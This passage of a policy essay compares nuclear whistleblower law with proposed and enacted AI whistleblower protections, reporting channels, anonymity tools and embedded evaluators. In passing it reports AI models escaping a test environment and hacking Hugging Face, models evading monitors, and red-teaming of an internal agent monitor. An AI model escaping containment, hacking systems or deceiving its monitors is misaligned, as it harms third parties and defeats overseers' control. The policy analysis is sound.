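The bill doesn't address immigration. Many AI researchers are in the United States on visas that depend on their employer, and someone on an H-1B visa normally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor or leave. Even the quickest Labor Department investigation would probably take longer. Gitau and colleagues propose that a worker who can credibly show retaliation should get permission, without first having to win her case, to stay and work for up to two years, renewable while the case continues.

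Their other proposals would put more pressure on employers:

- If a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report, the law would presume retaliation unless the company proved otherwise. California already has a similar presumption for some claims.
- The Labor Department could fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation, and an individual up to $10,000.
- Managers who deliberately retaliate could go to prison.
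- An employee could go public if other channels had failed or were futile, or if the danger was serious and imminent.

The bill imposes no fines, so the proposed ones would fix a weakness. They could reach $500 million for a company with $50 billion in revenue, thousands of times the maximum fine in the 1990s for retaliating against a nuclear worker.

The criminal penalties are harder to defend. Gitau and colleagues propose a maximum of one year in prison, or five in aggravated cases, which include retaliation against anyone who reported a substantial and specific danger to the public. Most AI safety reports fit that description, so the five-year maximum would usually apply. They expect few prosecutions and want the threat mainly as a deterrent, but it could also deter managers from dismissing employees who deserve it.

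Federal employees in the United States already have some protection for going public, so calling such protection unprecedented isn't quite right. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court sided with an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to cut security on flights. A broad right of this kind for private-sector staff would be new.

### The case against broader protection

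Nobody seems to have published a developed argument against the federal bill. Charlie Bullock told Lawfare's *A Right to Warn* podcast that he saw no giveaway to industry in the bill, and that the most one could say against it was that it didn't go far enough. Objections have to be pieced together from other debates, and some are reasonable.

Trade secrets are the most obvious reason to limit which disclosures the law protects. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* says legislators have to balance useful disclosures against companies' legitimate interest in secrecy, and concludes that the federal bill does this better than SB 53 while protecting more people. That is plausible for the bill as written, because it protects reports to people inside the company, public officials and members of Congress. Protecting disclosures to the public would change the balance, because officials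 can keep a design secret while they check a report, but a newspaper that prints the design ends its secrecy permanently. An employee might also go public because of a sincere but mistaken belief that the official channels are futile.

Employers could also complain that strong protection invites tactical reports. Suppose a researcher who expects to be dismissed for poor work files a safety concern a week before the dismissal. Under a 90-day presumption, the company would have to prove that it didn't retaliate, even if it had been preparing the dismissal for months. Nuclear managers told GAO in the 1990s that workers filed such reports, but had no figures. The airline procedure lets the Labor Department make someone who files a frivolous or bad-faith complaint pay up to $1,000 of the employer's legal costs, which would hardly discourage a researcher with millions of dollars in equity at stake.

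This is a better argument against the presumption than against the bill as a whole. A company that has been preparing a dismissal for months should have records to prove it. The presumption may also add little, because suspicious timing already counts in an employee's favour.

The bill's breadth is also a problem. Its definition of AI covers much ordinary software that learns from data, and its definition of an employer includes small businesses that have no compliance department. Someone with Paul's concerns about the kill-switch bill could object that Congress would be regulating employment across the economy to deal with a few companies. Congress could meet this objection by limiting the bill to developers above a certain size, but then the nurse would lose her protection. The burden on honest employers is probably light, since the bill only bars small businesses from punishing people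 for certain reports.

### What the laws require of the workplace

Most of these provisions protect individuals from retaliation but don't require companies to run a workplace where people feel able to speak up. The clearest example is the federal bill, which a developer could comply with by never retaliating, even if it ignored every warning. The bill doesn't require a company to set up a reporting channel, investigate a concern or reply to the person who raised it. Unlike Section 211, it doesn't even require a notice telling staff about their rights.

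SB 53 also requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to give covered employees a reasonable way to report dangers and violations anonymously inside the company. The company must update the person who made the report monthly on the investigation and on what it has done in response. It must also share these reports and its responses every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses.

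SB 53's monthly update requirement is more specific than anything in the NRC's 1996 policy, and it is legally binding. However, the law's largest fines, up to $1 million per violation, apply to failures such as not reporting an incident or not following a safety framework, and don't cover a failure to send the updates.

The EU directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal channel for reporting breaches of law, acknowledge a report within seven days, follow it up diligently and give feedback within three months. The Code of Practice comes closer to the NRC's idea of a good work environment. According to Kodama and Chen, its signatories must let staff challenge decisions about risk, keep risk managers independent, and give them the resources and incentives to judge risks correctly. They must also tell workers about their whistleblower policy every year. These commitments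 apply before anyone has suffered retaliation, but only to companies that chose to sign.

Nobody has reported that OpenAI punished the two employees who warned executives about test monitoring, so a law against retaliation would have given them nothing to enforce. If they were covered employees and had used the anonymous channel that SB 53 requires, OpenAI would have owed them a monthly update, but it could have met that duty by saying that it had looked into the matter and decided to continue as before.

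## What counts as a safety concern when the hazard is hard to define?

Nuclear law protects an employee who reasonably believes that her plant has broken a safety rule, even if she is wrong. AI laws and bills use much the same standard, but it is harder to define what AI staff must reasonably believe, because few rules specify how a developer must build or test a model, and experts disagree about which models are dangerous.

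### What a nuclear engineer can point to

Suppose a reactor engineer thinks that technicians did not properly test a pump that would cool the fuel in an emergency. The plant's licence includes technical specifications, which list the equipment that has to work, how often staff must test it, and how long the reactor may keep running if it fails. For one set of emergency cooling equipment, that limit is often 72 hours. The NRC's quality rules, in Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50, also require staff to follow written test procedures with limits for an acceptable result. If the technicians ran the pump at the wrong flow, the engineer can name the rule they broke.

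To decide how much a fault like this matters, the NRC estimates, where it can, how far the fault raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core, using a model of which combinations of failures would cause an accident. It then gives the finding a colour, from green for an increase of less than one in a million, through white and yellow, to red for more than one in ten thousand. The hole in the lid at Davis-Besse was rated red. An untested pump that turns out to work would probably be rated green at most.

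Written limits don't remove the need for judgement. Davis-Besse's technical specifications allowed small leaks from joints but none through the metal of the reactor vessel or its pipes. Managers attributed the boric acid found on the reactor vessel to leaking joints, so they treated a leak that should have shut the plant down as one the licence allowed.

### She doesn't have to be right

The pump engineer does not need to prove that anyone broke a rule. Section 211, as reproduced in OSHA's *Energy Reorganization Act (ERA)*, protects an employee who tells her employer about an "alleged violation". The NRC referred to "alleged or possible violations" in its 2005 guidance and noted that the Labor Department and the courts had interpreted protected activity broadly.

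Judges normally require that an engineer who reports a safety problem actually believed it existed, and that a reasonable person with her training and information could have believed it too. According to the Department of Labor's *Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Digest*, a guide to decided cases, the problem need not be new or substantial, and her motive does not determine whether she is protected. If she reports that a pump failed a test and it passes when the plant repeats the test, she is still protected.

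An employee's concern must relate "definitively and specifically" to nuclear safety, and courts will not protect an "incidental inquiry or superficial suggestion". This requirement is easy to meet. In *Bechtel Construction v. Secretary of Labor* (1995), a federal appeals court protected a carpenter at a Florida plant who had repeatedly questioned his foreman about how the crew handled contaminated tools. He had filed no formal complaint, but he had objected to a particular practice.

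Written rules make it much easier to show that a belief was reasonable. *Whistleblowing as a Shield* (El Touny, 2026) proposes nuclear whistleblower law as a model for AI and gives the example of an engineer at the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas who pointed out that the soil covering buried safety pipes did not meet federal requirements and refused to write a report justifying it. His employer, Enercon, dismissed him in 2012. OSHA ordered the company to reinstate him, and Enercon appealed. The engineer could cite a federal requirement for the soil, but an AI engineer who refused to sign off on a test environment would often have no such requirement to cite.

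### No rule and no agreement

Signatories of the Right to Warn letter complained that many AI risks are not yet regulated. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, addressed this problem at a Senate hearing in September 2024. She said that many of the practices that worried staff "are not illegal", so a would-be whistleblower has to guess whether, for example, her concern is financial enough for the SEC (transcript in Tech Policy Press, *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI*). William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who had signed the letter, asked senators to protect people who report a suspected harm or risk to society, as well as those who report a suspected violation.

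Congress could do what Saunders asked by changing a definition. Toner raised a harder problem in *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), telling the subcommittee that experts "disagree wildly" about what to expect from AI and that no high-quality, neutral method exists for settling the disagreement.

This disagreement should not stop an employee from showing that her belief is reasonable. If many qualified researchers share her fear, her employer will struggle to call it unreasonable just because others don't. It hurts her more when a law requires her to believe in a danger of a particular size or kind, and the AI definitions mostly do:

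| Rule | What the report must be about | What the person must believe |
|---|---|---|
| Section 211 (nuclear) | An "alleged violation" of nuclear law | Reasonable belief, under decided cases |
| SB 53, reports to officials or managers | A "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's transparency rules | "Reasonable cause to believe" it |
| SB 53, anonymous internal channel | The same | Belief "in good faith" |
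| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not passed) | An "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability" | "Reasonably believes" it |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | A breach of the AI Act | Reasonable grounds to think the report is true |
| EU Code of Practice | Systemic risks from the company's models | Reasonable grounds to think the information is true |

California's definition is the narrowest. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as give expert-level help with a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's control.

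SB 53 lets an employee use its anonymous channel if she holds her concern in good faith, even if the concern isn't reasonable. But its ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for the concern. If her manager worked out who had sent the report, the law might not protect her job.

The federal bill sets no casualty threshold. An "AI violation" can be a breach of federal law or a failure to "appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI "by theft or other means".

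Sayidali and colleagues defend the phrase "substantial and specific" by pointing out that federal employees have relied on it for decades and that courts have not required them to foresee a catastrophe. But courts require more than a worry. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a police chief had told a newspaper that short staffing was making parks and roads less safe. A federal appeals court held that judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be, and should not count speculative harms. The chief won her job back in 2011. Judges would probably look to cases like hers when interpreting the AI bill.

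EU rules depend less on the employee's own estimate of danger. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so a company that ignores a serious danger may be breaking the law. According to Kodama and Chen, signatories to the Code of Practice must manage risks from weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A researcher who found that a model was good at manipulating people could report it under the Code, but manipulation is not on California's list.

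### A test environment that can reach the internet

Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer thinks the environment where the company tests models' hacking skills can reach the internet. She has found a server that forwards requests to the outside, but she doesn't know whether any model would use it.

A court hearing a nuclear case would recognise this kind of concern because, like the pump engineer, she has identified a particular piece of equipment that may not work as intended. However, she cannot point to a rule requiring the company to isolate the environment.

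Under SB 53 she would have to connect the server to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, but nobody seems to have reported injuries or damage on that scale. So an engineer who had predicted the attack exactly might still not have met the threshold. She could argue that the next target might be a hospital network, and a court might accept that as a foreseeable risk. But the pump engineer would probably not meet the same threshold, because a reactor has backup pumps and one untested pump rarely leads to a disaster. Companies that rely on layers of protection need to hear about faults that are not catastrophic by themselves.

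California's list of critical safety incidents, which developers must report to the state, has a similar gap. FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* includes a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. A model that used an open connection without deceiving its developer might not qualify.

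The federal bill would probably protect the engineer. Its security definition covers people acquiring a model but not a model escaping, so she would do better to describe a substantial and specific danger. She can name the server, the route and the models under test, and the harm could happen the next time someone runs the test. But the bill covers such a danger only if there has been a failure to respond to it. If nobody had heard of the problem before her first email, the company could argue that it had not yet failed to do anything.

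In Europe the answer might depend on whether the company has released the model. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which Kodama and Chen quote, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company could argue that this exclusion covers an unreleased model it is testing. The Code of Practice would be a safer basis for her report, since it names both cyber offence and loss of control.

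The events of 2026 have made her case easier. Before July, a manager could have called the danger speculative, and under the *Chambers* factors a judge might have agreed. That argument is harder to make after the Hugging Face attack and the escape of another OpenAI model onto the internet in September. Sayidali and colleagues now cite the Hugging Face attack as their example of a danger an employee should be able to report. Prosecutors have also charged an OpenAI engineer with planting a recording device, which makes insider theft easier to take seriously, though they have yet to prove the charge. Mass-casualty weapons and a permanent loss of human control are still predictions.

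A standard that depends on past incidents gives more help to people who warn of a problem after it has caused an incident than to those who warn beforehand. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about test monitoring did so before the attack, when they had much less evidence to cite.

### A model that nobody can monitor

Suppose a researcher believes a new training method will make the company's models impossible to monitor, because models trained with it no longer write out reasoning that staff can check. No model has done any harm, and she can't say when one might or what it would do.

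Her belief is reasonable, since researchers from several leading companies have argued publicly for preserving this kind of monitoring, but that may not be enough. SB 53 lists models that evade their developer's control, but she would still have to explain how losing the ability to monitor them could lead to mass casualties. The law treats a model's deception of its monitors as a possible critical incident, but it doesn't cover a company's decision to give up monitoring, even though staff might then be unable to tell whether the model was deceiving them. Under the federal bill, the company would argue that the danger was neither likely nor imminent.

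The EU Code suits her best. It lists loss of control as a risk, and she needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true but doesn't have to show that her forecast is right. She knows what the training method is and what it did to the models' written reasoning.

Nuclear rules treat a loss of monitoring as a problem in its own right. A reactor's technical specifications require working instruments to detect leaks of cooling water. If the instruments fail and staff cannot restore them or use a permitted substitute in time, the operator must shut the reactor down, whether or not anything is leaking. An engineer can therefore report the loss of leak detection itself as a violation. Legislators could similarly make the loss of an AI safeguard reportable without requiring staff to predict the accident that might follow.

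The researcher could also make her concern more specific by measuring the problem. She might plant 100 examples of misbehaviour and find that the monitor catches 90 with the old method and 40 with the new one. The company might reply that it has other safeguards, which may be a good answer but would not make her concern unreasonable. An employee without the access or computing power to run such an experiment would have a much weaker case, even if she was right.

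### Can a company write its own yardstick?

Because SB 53 makes a large developer's published safety framework binding, staff have something like a nuclear plant's technical specifications. If the developer has committed in its framework to isolating test environments from the internet, the engineer with the suspicious server can report a breach, whatever her job title, without showing that the risk meets the 50-casualty threshold. Sayidali and colleagues overlook this basis for reporting when they write that SB 53 protects safety disclosures only above the catastrophic threshold.

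Toner gave the Senate an example of conduct that a framework could have made a violation. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint safety board to approve launches, but according to public reports, Microsoft released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the board's approval. An employee worried about this at the time could have cited a breach of internal process, but probably not of any law. If a large developer's framework now promised that such a board would approve every launch, launching without that approval would be a violation.

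Vague promises are much less useful. If a framework commits a company to "appropriate" containment, the engineer still has to argue about what is appropriate, which she could have done without the framework. But a company cannot easily write a precise limit for something it doesn't know how to measure. Toner testified that companies had no clear idea of what testing was sufficient, so launch dates could end up determining how much safety work they did.

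Developers can also rewrite their frameworks, as Anthropic did when it weakened its commitments to pause. SB 53 requires a company to publish a material change and its reasons within 30 days, but the company does not need anyone's permission to make the change. An employee can still report a breach of the old version, so she should keep a record of which version applied at the time.

Nuclear companies can change some of their own rules as well. Under 10 CFR 50.59, an operator may alter its plant or procedures without NRC approval if the change doesn't affect the technical specifications and meets several criteria, such as not increasing the likelihood of an accident more than minimally. It must document its reasoning and report the changes to the NRC at least every two years. It can change the technical specifications only if the NRC amends its licence.

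A similar division could work for AI. Developers need to update their test methods because models change so quickly, and they could do so freely, but they would need an outside body's approval to remove a core safeguard. Without some protected minimum, binding frameworks give a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague language, because the more precisely the company describes its safeguards, the more violations its staff can report.

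Frameworks therefore can't replace protection for people who report dangers. The monitoring researcher may be warning about a method that nobody had thought of when the company wrote its framework.

### Policy disputes

An employer could reasonably object that a loose definition would flood the reporting channel with policy disputes. The Right to Warn letter, for example, lists entrenched inequality among the risks of AI. Staff at AI companies also disagree about how fast to develop the technology, and someone who loses that argument might raise it again as a safety concern. Important reports could get lost, and managers might hesitate to discipline anyone who had filed a report.

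Sorting reports is usually considered the recipient's job. The NRC expects companies to receive some concerns that are unimportant or mistaken, and to rank them. Nuclear law protects an engineer who reports a pump fault before anyone has determined how serious the fault is. Under SB 53's threshold, an employee must instead estimate the number of casualties before she knows whether the law protects her. She may see only one part of the system, which makes that estimate difficult, and she could lose her job if she gets it wrong.

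The NRC can sort safety concerns well because it has risk models for each plant and decades of data on equipment failures. Nobody has an equivalent for AI. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ranks how dangerous a model's capabilities are, but that ranking doesn't help the person who receives a concern decide whether a leaky test environment matters more than a weak monitor. That person could still begin with simple questions, such as whether the company relies on the safeguard in question and whether a similar fault has already caused an incident.

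Since 2012, federal whistleblower law has excluded disclosures about lawful policy decisions, unless the employee reasonably believes that they reveal wrongdoing or a substantial and specific danger. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has no such exclusion, and adding one would answer much of the objection about policy disputes. An employee who argued that her company should build AI more slowly would not be protected, but she could still be protected for reporting that she believes it is skipping a containment test to meet a launch date.

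An AI law should therefore be strict about how specific a concern is and lenient about how severe it is. It could require the employee to identify the model or system, the safeguard she thinks is missing or failing, and the kind of harm she fears. A general warning that AI might kill everyone would not meet that standard. The engineer with the suspicious server would meet it easily, and the monitoring researcher could too, without having to guess how many people might die.

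## Who would receive reports from AI staff, and could they act on them?

An employee of an AI company who wants to warn a government about a danger can report to several public bodies, but most of them would struggle to check her claim. The NRC can send an inspector to look at the equipment an employee describes, sometimes on the same day, whereas no American agency keeps inspectors inside an AI company. Outside evaluators have started work at Anthropic and signed agreements with OpenAI, but the companies chose them and control much of what they see.

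### An allegation at the NRC

Suppose a mechanic thinks crews are testing an emergency pump with a gauge that nobody has calibrated for years. She can phone the NRC, write to it, or tell one of its inspectors at the plant. The agency calls her report an allegation. She only has to claim that something is improper or inadequate, not that anyone has broken a rule. Problems that come up in routine official conversations with plant staff don't count as allegations unless the employee suspects wrongdoing or is unhappy with how the company handled the matter. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about test monitoring would have qualified for this exception after reading the reply.

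NRC staff log the report and take it to an Allegation Review Board, a panel of agency managers and specialists. Under an NRC directive, the board's chair makes the final decision. The agency can inspect the pump, ask the company to investigate, refer the matter to another agency, or open an investigation if someone seems to have broken the rules on purpose. It also sends the mechanic a written summary of her concern so she can correct any misunderstanding before anyone investigates the wrong problem.

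Asking the company to investigate is the most controversial option, because the mechanic may have gone to the NRC to avoid that. The NRC is not supposed to ask if the request would expose her, or if the managers she accuses would run the inquiry. When it does ask, it has to decide whether the company's answer is good enough. The practice saves staff time. According to the NRC, its staff spent about 64,000 hours following up technical allegations in fiscal 1998 and 32,500 in fiscal 2002. Much of that fall reflected a drop in the number of allegations, but the agency also credited its efforts to refer more of them to companies and to check others during inspections it had already planned.

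When the NRC finishes its work, it writes to the mechanic again to explain what it did and whether it substantiated her concern. By 2012 the NRC aimed to close 70% of allegations within 150 days, 90% within 180 days and all within 360. Anyone who waits longer than six months gets an interim letter. POGO complained that the agency's guidance involved the person who raised the concern mainly at the beginning and end of the process, and wanted inspectors to keep talking to her throughout. That seems sensible, since she may know better than they do where to look.

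An AI regulator would need to finish reviews in less than 150 days. The OpenAI employees' warnings came only a few months before the Hugging Face attack, so a 150-day review might have ended after the attack.

### Inspectors who work at the plant

The NRC has traditionally stationed at least two resident inspectors at each operating reactor site. They work there full time, go to the plant's daily meetings, read its problem reports and watch tests. Under 10 CFR 50.70, the company must give them an office where they can talk without being seen or overheard, and its staff may not announce that an inspector has arrived. During an inspection, 10 CFR 19.15 lets any worker tell an inspector privately about a suspected violation.

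If the mechanic tells a resident inspector about the gauge, the inspector can walk to the pump and read the calibration sticker without revealing that she reported it, because inspectors look at gauges every day. An agency that has to request the records from the company by letter can't hide its interest so easily, and whoever opens the letter may guess who prompted it.

Resident inspectors can still miss things. Davis-Besse had them while acid was eating through its reactor lid. Inspectors may also grow too close to the people they inspect, so the NRC normally limits them to seven years at one site.

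### Which public bodies could act on an AI report?

A public body that receives a report may have no power to investigate it, compel the company to hand over evidence, or order changes. The table shows these powers separately, with the NRC for comparison.

| Body | Receive a staff report | Investigate | Compel evidence | Order a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC (nuclear) | Yes, on any nuclear safety concern | Yes, with inspectors on site | Yes | Yes |
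| California Office of Emergency Services | Only about critical safety incidents | Reviews reports | No | No |
| California attorney general | Yes | Yes | Yes, by subpoena | Through a court |
| New York attorney general | Yes, through a confidential portal | Yes | Yes, by subpoena | Through a court |
| European AI Office | Yes, through an online tool | Yes, including tests of models | Yes | Yes |
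| SEC | Yes, on securities violations | Yes | Yes, by subpoena | Yes, under securities law |
| Congress | Yes | Yes | Committees can; individual members can't | Only by passing a law |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No dedicated channel for AI staff, it seems | With the company's agreement | No | No |

California's Office of Emergency Services gets most of its reports from the companies. Kodama and Chen explain that developers must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days, and must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries could help the state check an employee's claim, for example by showing whether her company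 mentioned that its internal agents can evade monitoring, if she reports that it knows they can.

But she would be unwise to report only to that office. SB 53 doesn't list it among the recipients risk staff can safely report to, so she would have to rely on section 1102.5, which doesn't cover dangers that break no law. The office also can't fine anyone. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for penalties.

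The attorney general can subpoena documents and ask a court to order changes, and Rob Bonta has shown he is willing to use these powers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that he called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" at OpenAI. But he sued four months after the attack, and he says his subpoenas produced little. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows OpenAI's agreements with Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, the company made 20 concessions when they allowed it to restructure. One requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in decisions about safety and security. An employee who saw directors put a release date ahead of safety for financial reasons could report that to Bonta, whether or not the company had broken SB 53.

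In September 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, asked workers to report unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies through her office's portal. Her invitation is broader than the laws behind it. Mondaq, a legal publisher, lists a state law on data security, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and, from January 2027, the RAISE Act, which will require large developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits hacking, is useful because models have broken into other organisations' systems this year, but it would do little for a researcher who thinks a model could help someone make a pathogen.

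The European AI Office's formal powers come closest to the NRC's. Since August 2026 the European Commission, through this office, has been able to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself or through independent experts, and ask for access to source code. It can require a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can fine a company that refuses to cooperate up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signatories to the Code of Practice must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, so the office can also compare a staff report with what the company has told it. But these powers are only a few months old, and they are weaker for models that a company uses internally and hasn't released in Europe.

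The SEC can enforce only securities law, but Congress can take up any subject. Its committees can issue subpoenas. Individual members can only ask questions and attract publicity, which can force a company to admit a problem but not to fix it. Warren and Trahan, for example, wrote to Sam Altman and cited Microsoft's unapproved test of GPT-4 in India, which Microsoft had denied until a former OpenAI employee spoke out.

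Staff at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, test frontier models and could understand a technical warning, but they depend on voluntary agreements with the developers. An attorney general's office can force a company to produce records, but it probably needs outside help to tell whether they show that a monitor is failing. California may make such help easier to find. Lau and colleagues report that the state passed laws in September to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors.

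### Can a report be verifiably anonymous?

The Right to Warn letter asked for a "verifiably anonymous" reporting process. OpenAI says its Integrity Line keeps employees anonymous, but they have no obvious way to verify this.

Some newspapers already run systems close to what the letter describes. SecureDrop, an open-source tool, works roughly like this:

1. The source opens the site through Tor, a network that relays her traffic through several computers, so that no single one knows both where she is and what she is visiting.
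2. The site gives her a random code name and doesn't ask for her name or email address.
3. It encrypts what she sends, and the recipient reads it on a computer that never connects to the internet.
4. She returns later with the code name to read questions and answer them.

Outsiders can inspect the software, and Tor hides her location even from the people who run the site.

The recipient also needs to know that the report comes from a real employee. *How to Leak a Secret* (Rivest, Shamir and Tauman, 2001) describes a way to show this, called a ring signature. The employee signs the report using her own secret key and the public keys of, say, 200 colleagues. Anyone can then confirm that one of the 201 people signed it, but not which one, and her colleagues don't have to take part in the signing. Staff would need to publish their public keys beforehand and keep their secret keys away from the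 company. No frontier developer seems to offer this.

Keeping a reporter's name confidential doesn't help much if only a few people could have written the report. A leaked document that 800 people can read has 800 possible sources, but if four people run the monitor for a training run, a manager guessing at random has a one in four chance of identifying which of them made a report. The manager's odds are better if one of the four objected in a meeting the week before.

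Monitored devices make it easier to guess who made a report. Security software on a company laptop can record which files an employee opened, what she copied and whether she connected to Tor. Using her own device on another network and writing from memory would be safer, but she would then have less evidence to offer. Even her own phone may not be private, since OpenAI's security staff asked employees to unlock theirs during the leak investigation in September.

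Reporting anonymously can weaken an employee's retaliation case, because a manager who worked out who made the report could deny knowing.

### Keeping a name secret

The NRC relies more on confidentiality than on anonymity. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #8*, the agency accepts anonymous allegations but prefers to know who is making them so that it can check that it has understood, ask more questions during the investigation and send the person its findings. It tries to keep the person's name from the company and the public, but may have to disclose it, for example under a court order. It can rarely investigate a retaliation complaint without revealing who complained.

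Passing a report to another regulator could expose the name of the person who made it. In 2001 some state officials told the NRC that they didn't want referrals without the person's name, and the agency had to ask states whether they could keep names from the public. AI reports would raise the same question, because a warning about one model might concern officials in Sacramento, Washington and Brussels.

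The SEC lets a person report anonymously through a lawyer, who knows her name and passes on the agency's questions. She has to identify herself to the SEC only before it pays her an award. An AI regulator could copy this for staff who don't yet trust it, of whom there may be many at present. But a regulator that routinely examined every company's test environments would protect a member of a four-person team better than encryption or a lawyer, because its interest in her team's environments would not look unusual.

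### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match this. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's essay but didn't announce similar commitments. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people, argues for working on site. It says that checks on a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

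By mid-October Anthropic had gone further, giving six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can question those publicly. Model architecture, customer data and legally privileged information are off limits.

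Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues working on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. It compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep examiners inside the largest banks. The other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the company's assessment of chemical and biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

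OpenAI's four agreements are with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six Apollo staff will work inside the company for four months. Transluce, a non-profit that studies how models behave, gets six weeks from early December to review how OpenAI tests its models for deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access, and that Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It also says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the program doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

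The limits on evaluators' contact with staff matter most for anyone who wants to raise a concern. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives Apollo a list of approved employees. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, OpenAI must be involved before they have a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, that this kind of work has no set standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

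Requiring evaluators to notify a developer's management whenever staff approach them may be a reasonable way to start a pilot, but it makes the evaluators nearly useless as a place to report. Under the same terms, a resident inspector at a nuclear plant would have to notify the plant's management whenever a mechanic came to talk to him.

| | NRC resident inspectors | METR at Anthropic | Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI |
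|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose them | The regulator | The company | The company |
| Conversations with staff | Any worker can speak to them privately | Company encourages staff to share information | Apollo can speak freely only to approved staff |
| What they can't see | Very little | Customer data, privileged material, model architecture | Anything outside the agreed scope, unless OpenAI grants it |
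| What they can do about a danger | Report it to an agency that can fine the company or shut the plant | Publish, with narrow redactions | Publish, with redactions; Transluce can also go to a board committee |

Evaluators also differ from NRC inspectors in how they are funded. Nuclear companies fund most of the NRC's budget, but they do so through compulsory fees to the government, which a company can't stop paying if it dislikes an inspector's report. Anthropic accepts in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Yet it is paying Accenture, a consultancy that already runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture is far too big to depend on Anthropic, but it has a partnership to protect. A group of evaluators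 argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company.

Non-profits avoid this problem if they can raise money elsewhere. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI does cover computing, equipment and workspace. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. The companies still control access, however, and may not grant it again to an evaluator that offends them.

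METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new weaknesses. They might have known where to look much sooner if they could have heard privately what staff had told executives about monitoring.

The companies could let employees report concerns to evaluators without giving up control of company secrets. An agreement could let any employee speak to an evaluator in private, and let the evaluator pass a serious concern to the board or a regulator without naming the employee. Transluce has part of this arrangement, since it can take disputes to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive its unredacted findings. The law would have to change too, because SB 53 doesn't protect an employee who reports to an evaluator.

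### Help before reporting

AIWI and similar organisations help people decide whether and where to report. AIWI's Contact Hub helps AI staff find lawyers. Kodama and Chen recommend the Hub and a list of support organisations from the US House of Representatives, and say that many whistleblower lawyers offer a free consultation. AIWI has also run a service called Third Opinion, which lets insiders ask independent experts questions anonymously and without revealing confidential information. The engineer who found a server that connects her company's test environment to the internet could ask in general terms whether this setup is dangerous.

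Psst, a non-profit co-founded by Amber Scorah, lets people leave encrypted information in a digital safe. Its staff can look for others with a similar concern before anyone has to act. This suits someone who has noticed one odd decision and doesn't know whether colleagues have noticed others. Several people who come forward together are also harder to single out than one.

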